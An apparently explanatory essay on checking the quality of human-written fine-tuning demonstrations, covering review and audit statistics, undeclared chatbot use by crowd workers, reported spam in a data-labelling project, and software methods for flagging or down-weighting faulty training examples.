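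Suppose a writer answers the metformin prompt with "Nausea, diarrhoea and low blood sugar." Low blood sugar doesn't belong on the list. The answer typically goes through automatic checks, then to a reviewer who can approve it, return it or rewrite it, and often to a second reviewer. Finally, someone audits a sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch.

Software can easily tell whether an answer is empty, duplicated or in the wrong language, and a language model can look for less obvious faults. OpenAI had its models screen every task in *GDPval* for problems such as missing files or work that looked too easy, but told the experts to treat the results as suggestions.

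In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) at Meta had Llama 3 70B grade people's answers to questions about images. It gave each answer "Good", "Minimum" or "Insufficient" on comprehensiveness, grammar, following instructions and tone, and researchers agreed with all four grades for 80% of 397 answers. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with the model 83% of the time, but most of that agreement could be chance. The model graded about 90% of answers "Good", and the researchers were only slightly stricter. If the researchers gave that grade to 88% of answers, both would say "Good" for 79% even if their grades were unrelated. The researchers also saw the model's grades before giving their own. None of the criteria covered truth, so the metformin answer could easily have passed.

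The next check in Meta's system comes from experienced reviewers with extra training and higher pay. They grade each answer on several criteria, and software combines the grades into a score. With grades $g_i$ out of 5 and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the score is

$$S=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i}{5}.$$

If the score is below the project's threshold, the answer goes back to its writer with comments and stays out of the training data. In the paper's example, helpfulness and truthfulness each have a weight of 30% and harmlessness has 40%. An answer with grades of 3 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness scores 70%, while an answer with grades of 5, 1 and 5 scores 76%. A threshold of 75% would therefore let through only the less truthful answer. A project can prevent this by also setting a minimum grade for truthfulness.

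Baichuan combined writing with review. Lin and colleagues had several models answer each prompt, then used software to send the answers to people who specialised in that type of prompt. These specialists ranked the answers and edited the best one if it fell short, sometimes with a model's critique to work from. Comparing answers can help reviewers notice a false symptom that only one answer mentions, but it doesn't expose a misconception that all the models share. Lin and colleagues do not say how many faults this step caught.

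Other projects send each item through several people. For *GDPval*, a generalist checked that each task met the project's requirements, then someone from the relevant occupation checked that a colleague could complete it with the information provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. For *Finch* (2025), a test of AI on finance and accounting work, two people usually reviewed each item. About 40% of the items needed revision, and more than 20 items went through three or more rounds. The whole process took over 700 hours of expert time. In the Polish campaign behind *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, the writers also met weekly to discuss their tasks.

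The number of revisions shows that reviewers found things to change, but not how much they missed. *GDPval* has a rare figure on what remained after review. After an average of five reviews, professionals still rated about one task in ten as poorly specified (8.4% underspecified and 2.3% overspecified). These ratings are partly a matter of opinion, and real requests from clients are often vague too.

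### What does a second reviewer add?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 demonstrations are bad. A reviewer fixes 60% of the bad ones but also introduces errors into 1% of the good ones, for example by changing a true statement to a false one. That leaves 40 of the original bad demonstrations and adds 9 new ones, so 4.9% of the set is now bad. A second reviewer helps less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first.

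| | Bad from the start | Spoiled in review | Total bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| After one reviewer | 40 | 9 | 4.9% |
| After a second, independent reviewer | 16 | 13 | 2.9% |
| After a second reviewer who misses everything the first left | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |

In the last row, the second reviewer fixes nothing and spoils 1% of the 951 good items, so the company pays for a review that makes its data worse. Even if this reviewer fixed 60% of the items the first one had spoiled, 5.3% of the set would still be bad.

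More generally, if a share $b$ of the items is bad, and each independent reviewer fixes a share $c$ of the bad items and spoils a share $s$ of the good ones, the share that is bad after another review is

$$b'=(1-c)\,b+s\,(1-b).$$

Repeated reviews bring the share of bad items towards $s/(c+s)$, which is 1.6% for $c=0.6$ and $s=0.01$. Adding more such reviewers would not bring it lower, and if the set started with only 1% bad items, review would raise the share. Having the reviewer explain each proposed change to the writer, who can object, should mean that review spoils fewer good answers.

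Reviewers' misses are seldom independent, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Suppose 60 of 100 bad demonstrations have obvious faults, which any reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 40 have subtle ones, which any reviewer catches 15% of the time. One reviewer catches 60 of the 100. After a second reviewer, about 30 remain, nearly all with subtle faults, compared with 16 if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

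In the SQL collection Spider 2.0, the creators' second round of checks led to few corrections, but Jin and Zhu later found many faults. A low number of corrections in a later round may mean that the data is clean, or that the reviewers can't see the remaining errors.

A project can estimate how much its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same items separately. Suppose each finds 60 faults, and 36 of these are the same. One reviewer has then found 36 of the other's 60, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all faults, there must be

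$$\frac{60\times 60}{36}=100$$

in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and counting how many of the next catch have marks. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults. In the example with obvious and subtle faults, the two reviewers would have about 50 in common, and the formula would give about 73 instead of 100. A more direct test is to plant known mistakes among the items and count how many each reviewer catches, though the planted mistakes have to be as subtle as the real ones.

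### Reviewers who think like the writers

If a writer wrongly believes that metformin often causes low blood sugar, a reviewer who shares that belief will approve the wrong answer. Companies increase this risk when they promote reviewers from among their writers. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's researchers first read every task to find the people who did consistently good work. They trained these people as reviewers, and the best of them became lead reviewers who chose and trained others.

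Good writers who are promoted to reviewer know the guidelines and can recognise poor work. But they have absorbed the same guidelines and examples as the people they review, and each round of promotion favours those who judge work as the existing reviewers do. OpenAI's researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved, which would catch a drop in standards but not a mistake the researchers shared. *Finch* had one of its five team members review every query full time. This kept standards uniform, but errors that person couldn't recognise could remain anywhere in the dataset.

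Weekly meetings have a similar drawback. They help writers and reviewers settle on one standard, including a mistaken one if a respected colleague argues for it.

A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they check the answer in a different way from the first. For the metformin answer, one person could judge whether it is clear and complete, while another compares each claim with the official leaflet. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict also helps, because someone who knows a colleague has approved an answer may read it less carefully.

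### What rewriting does to an answer

When a reviewer rewrites answers instead of returning them, the reviewer's own habits enter the data. Suppose 40 people write equal shares of a dataset, and four reviewers rewrite 30% of it, split evenly. Each reviewer then shapes 7.5% of the answers, three times a single writer's share. If one reviewer dislikes contractions or always adds a closing summary, that habit will appear in the training data more often than any one writer's.

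This may be harmless or even useful, since a consistent style seems to help when the dataset is small, but developers should know it is happening. If they save each answer before and after editing, they can measure how reviewers change length and wording, and tell reviewers to leave sound sentences alone.

There is little direct evidence on how reviewers' styles affect demonstrations. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Wang and colleagues at Meta, in which writers revised a model's draft. Two groups of ten professional annotators answered the same questions about 714 images. One group could generate an answer with a version of Llama 3 and start from it, though the guidelines prohibited pasting it in. The other group wrote without help. Reviewers compared the two groups' answers without knowing which was which.

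| Type of question | Questions | Average words (draft / no draft) | More honest with a draft | More honest without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 494 | 48.5 / 38.3 | 17.4% | 13.6% |
| Text in the image | 45 | 43.3 / 26.7 | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Recognising objects | 44 | 58.8 / 32.7 | 6.5% | 30.4% |
| Understanding the scene | 40 | 90.1 / 48.9 | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| All, including two other types | 714 | 52.7 / 37.9 | 15.9% | 15.6% |

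The remaining comparisons were ties. Overall, the drafts made almost no difference to honesty, which here meant accuracy, and made the answers slightly more helpful. But the effect varied widely by type of question. Drafts helped people read text in images but hurt when they described scenes, because writers picked up details that the model had invented, even though they were looking at the image. Each group contains only 40 to 45 questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

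The drafts also made answers 39% longer and raised the average time by 23%, from 354 to 436 seconds, because people had to read several paragraphs before writing. Annotators still liked having a starting point and found the work less tiring. The experiment used a 2024 model. Current models probably invent fewer details, which would leave fewer mistakes to catch but could also make people less watchful.

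Automatic rewriting can change far more answers at once. At Baichuan, people sometimes read a sample of the data and listed its defects, and a model then searched the rest for those defects and rewrote the affected answers. This suits faults that recur in the same form, such as a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. But the model can also change answers that were fine. If it spoiled 1% of 100,000 good answers, it would create 1,000 bad ones, so a developer should audit a fresh sample after the rewrite as well as before it.

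### What can an audit show?

An audit estimates the quality of a whole set from a random sample. Suppose an auditor checks 180 demonstrations, the number of examples on which Meta compared its writers with its model, and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of a large set is bad, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{180}.$$

This probability is 5% when $p$ is about 1.7%, so at 95% confidence the audit rules out only error rates above that. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. A set as large as Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations could therefore contain about 450 bad ones even if an audit of 180 found none.

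If the auditor finds nine errors, the estimate is 5%. A 95% interval for the true rate, using a formula devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p=0.05$, $n=180$ and $z=1.96$. The result is 2.7% to 9.2%, or between about 730 and 2,540 bad demonstrations in a set of 27,540. To narrow this to about one percentage point either way, the auditor would have to check roughly 1,800.

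*QUEST* (2026), which trained AI research agents on model-written tasks, is one of the few projects to publish an audit of its final training set. Human reviewers practised on shared examples until they agreed, then checked 100 tasks with definite answers and 100 open-ended ones. Of the tasks with definite answers, 99% passed on both the question and the marking criteria. Of the open-ended tasks, 98% passed on the task itself and 96% on the marking criteria. By the same formula, a 96% pass rate in a sample of 100 is consistent with a fault rate of 1.6% to 9.8%, and a 99% pass rate with 0.2% to 5.4%. These ranges overlap too much to show whether either kind of task was better.

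All these intervals assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only 60% of bad items and finds none in 180 has ruled out only rates above 2.8%. If the same auditor also wrongly objects to 1% of good items and reports an error rate of 5%, the best estimate of the true rate is

$$\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.60-0.01}\approx 6.8\%.$$

A larger sample does nothing to correct this kind of mistake. It makes the interval narrower, but around the wrong number.

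A random sample also reveals little about individual writers. If one person wrote 2% of the set, a sample of 180 will contain about three or four of their answers, too few to show that this person always gets drug interactions wrong. To find such problems, reviewers need to sample some answers from every writer and every sensitive subject. They must then weight each group's results by its share of the set to estimate the overall error rate.

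### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Some projects use the audit to decide whether to keep a batch. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which collected people's judgements about videos, inspected a random 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected items were wrong, another person redid the entire batch.

In a batch of 100, inspectors check 20 items and reject the batch if at least three are wrong. How well this rule works depends on the batch size.

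| Bad items in a batch of 100 | Chance that the rule rejects the batch |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 15 | 62% |
| 20 | 82% |

A batch with 15 bad items therefore passes more than a third of the time. When it passes, inspectors have found at most two of the bad items, so at least 13 stay in the data even if the inspectors correct the ones they found. In a batch of 1,000 with the same error rate, inspectors would check 200 items and reject the batch about 98% of the time. The number of items inspected matters much more than the percentage, so a project with small batches should inspect a larger share of each one.

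Redoing a failed batch is reasonable when each judgement takes seconds, but rewriting 100 demonstrations could take days. It makes more sense for a reviewer to check every remaining demonstration in the batch and rewrite only what is wrong. If the failures all come from one writer, the reviewer can check only that person's work.

### Pay that rewards speed

Writers and reviewers often earn more per hour by working faster. A reviewer who is paid per item and approves one every two minutes earns five times as much per hour as a colleague who spends ten minutes checking sources. The faster reviewer may also look more productive to a manager, unless someone measures the errors each reviewer missed. Careful checking of professional work can be slow. In *GDPval*, experts took more than an hour on average to compare the answers to a single task.

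Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, although a strict quota can bring it back. A bonus for each fault found gives reviewers a reason to object to good answers. Paying reviewers for catching planted mistakes, with a deduction for false alarms, would reward accuracy.

Writers can now finish a task fastest by having a chatbot do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They expected a summary to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who pasted in a chatbot's summary after one minute would earn $60 an hour.

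### Undeclared chatbot text

Veselovsky and colleagues collected 46 summaries in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. They trained a classifier on summaries from before ChatGPT and on others that they generated with it. The classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the new summaries to a chatbot, depending on how certain it had to be. Keystroke records supported this result. They showed that people had typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier flagged none of those at the stricter setting. With so few summaries, the true share could have been from about 20% to 60%.

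A few weeks later, the researchers tried to prevent chatbot use on Prolific, a platform designed for academic studies. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Without restrictions, the estimated rate of chatbot use was 28%. It fell to about 16% when the researchers asked people directly not to use a chatbot and also either blocked copy and paste or showed the abstract as an image. Merely asking people to summarise in their own words made little difference. Of the 31 people with the clearest signs of chatbot use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted to it.

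Newer estimates vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They counted participants as probable chatbot users if the participants admitted using one or copied and pasted in a suspicious pattern. The rate was 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each figure comes from about 50 people, so the Prolific rate could be from 3% to 19%, but the gap is too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person or people working together.

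When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. When they simply asked participants on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no chatbot use. A developer may therefore gain more from choosing its writers carefully than from restrictions such as blocked pasting.

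In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed chatbot text in their data. Most of the 44 removed it, but six had kept some without labelling it. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The most common clues were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor guide, because the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though this difference could be due to chance. Style was more useful. Two people who read the answers suspected 30 participants, and the copying records or the participants' own admissions supported 24 of these suspicions. But the readers missed 11 participants whom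 the other evidence had flagged.

Software that detects chatbot text also makes mistakes, and the share of flagged writers who are innocent depends on how many writers use chatbots. Suppose a detector catches 90% of chatbot users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 8% of 1,000 writers use a chatbot, it flags 72 users and 46 innocent people, so a company that dismissed everyone flagged would be wrong about almost two in five of them. If 84% use one, it flags 756 users and 8 innocent people.

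*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) describes a way to measure false alarms when checking for AI-written answers. The researchers had chatbots answer the questions from seven surveys and compared the meaning of people's answers with the chatbots'. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer the method flags in those surveys must be a false alarm. The method would be harder to use on demonstrations, because two correct answers to the same question about metformin will resemble each other whoever wrote them.

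Chatbot text is less clearly a problem in a demonstration, where what matters is whether the answer is good, than in a survey meant to learn what people think. Developers now deliberately generate much of their training data with models. Veselovsky and colleagues found that suspected chatbot summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than human ones did, 40% compared with 31%. When they asked people directly not to use a chatbot, even the summaries that seemed to be human kept fewer of these terms.

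Undeclared chatbot use is still a problem. A company that pays a specialist for four hours and receives a chatbot's answer has paid far too much, and it may not know which model wrote the answer or whether the specialist read it. Writers who paste from the same chatbot may also all make the same mistake, and a reviewer who checks their work with that chatbot could approve every copy. If companies let writers use chatbots openly and recorded when they did, reviewers would at least know which answers to check against independent sources.

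### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

In 2025, Inc. magazine reported that Scale AI had lost control of what writers submitted to "Bulba Experts", a large project in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Frank Landymore summarises the report for Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into...* According to internal documents, contributors flooded the project between March 2023 and April 2024 with spam, which the documents defined as gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning.

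Former contractors told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees the work required, that many spammers still got paid, and that some returned after a ban by disguising their location. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributions recalled that another department had once added 800 spammers to the team. There weren't enough people to track them down. Scale AI's countermeasures included blocking contributors from entire countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would also have shut out honest workers. Supervisors were advised to check submissions with a detector called ZeroGPT, but such detectors were unreliable at the time. A similar program, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had made with ChatGPT.

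Business Insider separately found that Scale AI had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices*, anyone with a link could open the 85 documents that reporters reviewed, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. If those files included guidelines, a reviewer could not have been sure that writers had followed the official version.

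Scale AI rejected Inc.'s account as full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." The documents may be consistent with that statement, because contributors could have submitted a great deal of spam that reviewers later removed. Former contractors said there were too few people to catch it, which casts doubt on the safeguards, but they may not have seen every later check. Landymore's article gives no figure for how much spam reached Google. Google could have estimated this by auditing a random sample of each delivery.

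## Can software find or discount bad demonstrations?

Even an audit takes reviewers' time, so developers would like software to do some of the checking. Software can flag suspicious demonstrations for a person to read, or reduce their effect during training without anyone reading them.

### Scoring answers by their probability

If a model keeps giving an answer a low probability even while training on it, the answer doesn't fit the rest of the data and may be wrong. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues tested this idea in *DONKII* (2023; published 2024) on three collections of prompts and answers. They found six classes of error: wrong outputs, factual and arithmetic errors, stray text, prompts that leave out essential information, requests that a text-only model can't carry out, and broken formatting. One answer gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8.

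They compared four scores, each calculated from the probabilities of an answer's tokens and averaged over all passes through the data. Two invented answers of ten tokens each show how the scores can go wrong. In the first, one token names a false symptom and has a probability of 0.01, while the other nine are predictable, with a probability of 0.9 each. The second answer is correct but original, and each of its tokens has a probability of 0.5.

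| Score | False answer | Original answer | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.74 | 2.00 | The original one |
| Average probability | 0.81 | 0.50 | The original one |
| Lowest probability | 0.01 | 0.50 | The false one |
| Average lead of the strongest rival token | −0.68 | −0.20 | The original one |

(The last row assumes that the strongest rival has a probability of 0.05 next to the predictable tokens, 0.9 next to the false one and 0.3 throughout the original answer.)

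With three of the four scores, a reviewer would check the correct answer first. Only the lowest probability singles out the false one. On the real collections, however, average probability worked best, and the lowest probability did little better than chance, perhaps because most long answers contain at least one surprising word.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured success with average precision, which scores a list of answers ranked from most to least suspicious. For each bad answer, they calculated the share of bad answers from the top of the list down to and including that one, then averaged those shares. A random order scores roughly the share of bad answers in the whole list.

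| Collection | Source of the errors | Random order | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts | Inserted by the researchers | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Made by contributors and later corrected | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | Made by the model that wrote the answers | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The method gained 34 percentage points on artificial errors but only 13 and 10 on natural ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because each comes from whichever of four model sizes did best on that collection, and a developer without a list of known errors could not tell which size to choose. The smallest model was best for two of the collections, but on Super-Natural Instructions it scored 30.3%, worse than a random order.

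None of the collections consists of paid demonstrations for an assistant. The first two are older language datasets that researchers converted with prompt templates, and their answers average nine and six words. Alpaca's answers average 44 words, but a model wrote them. The experts who identified the natural errors found the task difficult. They sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds after conferring, so the team counted an error only if everyone agreed on it. This rule probably left out some of the subtlest faults, which are the ones developers most need help with.

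The scores may be more useful for groups of answers. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked whole tasks in Super-Natural Instructions by the median perplexity of their examples, average precision was 69.3%. A developer could rank writers in the same way to find those who repeat a mistake. But a writer with an unusual style would also rank high, so there is a risk of losing good but original work. Selecting for consistent style, as SCAR does, carries the same risk.

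### Language models as graders

A language model can also judge whether a demonstration is right. Few published figures show how often such graders reject good human demonstrations, but *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a grader's error rates on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that people judged correct and accepted 3% of those they judged incorrect. It rejected some true answers as not specific enough.

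Suppose a grader with these error rates checks 1,000 demonstrations, of which 100 are bad. It will flag 97 of the bad ones and 135 of the good ones. If the developer deletes everything flagged, only three bad demonstrations remain, but most of the deleted ones are good. If a reviewer reads the 232 flagged demonstrations instead, the developer can keep the good ones without paying for a review of the other 768.

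Software graders may judge human-written work more harshly than model-written work. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 2,686 short programs, some written by people and the rest by the same models, and compared the verdicts with the results of software tests. The judges tended to underrate the human-written programs. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted half of the programs that failed their tests. Tests can be wrong too. Before starting, the team discarded 59 of 460 problems because the human reference solution failed its own test.

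These judges are now old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a newer grader may still wrongly reject good human writing, so developers should measure how often it rejects demonstrations that reviewers have already approved.

An automatic grader can also overrate well-written answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and both human examiners and another model marked their answers. The model examiner gave too much credit for length and conventional style, and sometimes scored fatally flawed answers as close to a pass. It could therefore miss mistakes that are already hard to see in a specialist's answer.

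Graders seem more useful for suggesting errors than for making the final decision. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), experts marked claims that a source text did not support. A model then proposed further errors, which the experts reviewed. The number of confirmed errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, although the experts could not settle some of the suggestions.

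*AutoDataBench* (2026) proposes to judge data cleaning by its effect on a model trained on the cleaned data. It deliberately corrupts a dataset that teaches models to use software tools and hides the record of the changes. A language model then repairs, filters or adds to the data. The benchmark fine-tunes a small model on up to 16,000 of the resulting examples and measures how well that model uses tools. This is a better test than counting the errors found, because a cleaner could find many errors and still do harm by deleting many good examples.

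### Tracing a fault to its source

If a tuned model already has a known fault, software can try to find the training examples responsible. One common method, the influence function, estimates how a measure of the model's behaviour, $f$, would change if training gave the example $z$ slightly more weight:

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction of change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that raises the loss on the example fastest, $\nabla f$ is the direction that strengthens the behaviour fastest, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The score is positive if learning the example strengthens the behaviour.

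Deleting the examples that contribute most to a fault does not reliably fix it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to choose 2.5% of the tuning data for each of four models. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples so that they declined to answer made the models decline more often, and the effect was larger than when randomly chosen examples were rewritten in the same way. This suggests that developers should correct the demonstrations they trace instead of just removing them. It does not prove that the original answers caused the fault, since the new answers taught the desired behaviour directly.

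Deleting flagged demonstrations sometimes helps. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) analysed how 200 training pairs affected a small model's refusals. Retraining without the flagged pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, but this was the best result, and the dataset was very small.

Tracing from a single faulty output can also pick out training examples that only resemble it in wording. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead trace from a pattern inside the model that represents a general concept, and report similar accuracy with much less computation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also uses the model's internal activity, because calculations over all its parameters take so much computing power.

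*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. A company should therefore not blame a writer for a model's fault based on one attribution score.

### Learning how far to trust each person

If a dataset records who gave each answer, software can estimate each person's reliability during training. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand and colleagues do this for people who choose labels from a fixed list. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. If person $i$ has skill $\beta_i$ and there are $K$ possible labels, the probability that this person gives label $y$ to prompt $x$ is

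$$P(y\mid x,i)=\beta_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

Training raises the probability of the labels people actually gave. The strength with which a label pulls on the model, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, is

$$\frac{\beta_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\beta_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\beta_i)/K},$$

which is the probability that the label was not a guess. Suppose there are four options, and the model currently gives the right one 70% and each wrong one 10%.

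| | Skill 0.9 | Skill 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of giving the right label | 0.655 | 0.295 |
| Probability of giving a particular wrong label | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| Pull of a right label | 96% | 24% |
| Pull of a wrong label | 78% | 4% |

A surprising label from the skilled person therefore still changes the model a lot, while the same label from the unskilled person has almost no effect. Nobody has to supply the skill estimates, because the software starts with a value for each person and adjusts it along with the model. People whose labels fit the emerging pattern gain influence.

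In simulations, *REALM* beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same faulty labels in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 percentage points on average. It also ranked the simulated people correctly. On tasks with three or more options, its estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for a true skill of 0.9, and from 0.00 to 0.26 for a true skill of 0.1. It did worse with only two options, and in one case estimated a true skill of 0.9 as 0.28.

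Some of the simulated people were implausibly bad. Those with a skill of 0.1 were right 10% of the time, which is far worse than guessing on a question with two options. When two of them worked with one reliable person, ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model gave 26% accuracy and *REALM* gave 76%, and results like this raise the average gap between the two methods.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also used real labels from crowd workers. On three datasets, their method beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. But they built the training sets from the most and least reliable workers, which exaggerates the differences between workers. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were all of similar quality, the method made almost no difference. A company that screens its writers carefully may be closer to that case.

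A more basic obstacle is that demonstrations have no fixed list of labels. Suppose we replaced the random guess with a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the model gave a fluent but false word a probability of 1%, that word would be 500 times more likely under the model than under random choice. Even for a writer with a skill of 0.5, the formula would give the word 99.8% of its normal influence. Writers who make mistakes still write sensible English, so the method would need a realistic model of a bad answer, which Ghiasvand and colleagues leave for later work.

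### Skill estimation for robots and games

The formula comes from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, who trained software to act from human and simulated examples. In their version, a person's skill can depend on the situation. The software learns a list of numbers $f(s)$ for the abilities that situation $s$ requires and another list $\omega_i$ for the abilities of person $i$. The skill is

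$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For demonstrations, this could mean trusting a pharmacist on drug interactions but not on contract law.

The method beat its rivals in 21 of 23 settings. In one simulation, three demonstrators were each expert at a different task and acted competently only 10% of the time on the other two. The trained software earned an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were competent at every task, the software did slightly worse than they did (0.89 against 0.94), so discounting demonstrators slightly lowers the reward when it isn't needed.

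The gains with human data were smaller. Six people of varying ability guided a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. The method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven combinations of their data, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method, but with everyone's data both succeeded 78% of the time. On chess endgames, the method ranked five groups of players correctly by ability without seeing their ratings, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. For most of these experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each person the same skill level in every situation because letting it vary had not helped.

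Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that everyone mixes the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions, instead of assuming that mistakes are random. Suppose one writer lists low blood sugar in 80% of answers about metformin and another in 20%. An answer that lists it is then four times as likely to come from the first writer. Software can separate the two kinds of behaviour by learning to guess who produced each example.

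But it cannot identify which kind is good, because swapping "good" and "bad" explains the data equally well. The team therefore has an expert check five examples, though one was usually enough, and reverses all the labels if they are the wrong way round.

The method depends on demonstrators differing in skill. In simulated robot tasks where skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, nearly all the actions it labelled good were good. When skills ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the share fell to between 43% and 79%. The share rose to at least 88% after the robot practised in the simulation, but a model that gives medical advice has no safe place to practise. The team created the data by mixing the actions of one good and one bad program, so the data fitted the method's main assumption exactly.

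### Replacing suspicious answers

Other software ignores who wrote an answer and relies on the model's own knowledge. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, clean a dataset in four steps:

1. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and checking.
2. A checker compares both answers with the one in the dataset. If they agree, the example counts as clean.
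3. For each remaining question, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples in its prompt. A reviewing step combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to produce a replacement.
4. The software keeps the half of the replacements in which the model is most confident, and adds them to the clean examples for fine-tuning.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score to 59.5% when 30% of the training answers were wrong, and to 37.3% when 70% were wrong. When the data was first cleaned with *RobustFT*, the model scored 68.2% and 67.6%, respectively. These scores are only two or three points above the untuned model's, so most of the benefit came from avoiding damage. A simpler approach, in which the model picked out the clean examples itself, often did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

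Unlike *REALM*, this method can in principle handle free text, but the five test datasets mostly have short answers that are easy to compare. Two good answers about a wine stain may recommend different remedies, and a checker that looks for agreement could flag the difference as an error. The method may also overwrite the knowledge a developer hired a specialist to provide, because the specialist's correct answer looks faulty when the model is confidently wrong.

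### When many writers share a mistake

Suppose three people answer a series of questions with four options each. One is always right, and the other two always choose the same wrong option. If *REALM* learns the right answers, it must model two people as guessing, which gives a loss of $2\log 4\approx 2.77$ per question. If it learns the wrong answers, it must model only one person as guessing, and the loss is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. Training therefore favours the wrong answers and gives the only reliable person the lowest estimated skill.

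The simulations in the paper did not include this case. In the simulation with completely predictable errors, each person was wrong in a different way. In another, everyone's errors tended towards the same wrong option but were not always that option, and the method kept its advantage. The method can therefore work when people's mistakes overlap somewhat, but not when a majority consistently makes the same mistake. A base model that already gives the right answer a high probability may also keep favouring it over the majority's answer, at least early in training.

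Each method depends on a different assumption about errors, so a shared mistake affects each one differently.

| Method | Assumption about errors | Effect of a widely shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability scores | Bad answers don't fit the rest of the data | The mistake looks normal and correct answers look suspicious |
| Model as grader | The grader can recognise the error | The grader approves the mistake if it has the same misconception |
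| *REALM* and Beliaev and colleagues | People who err choose at random | People who make the mistake gain influence |
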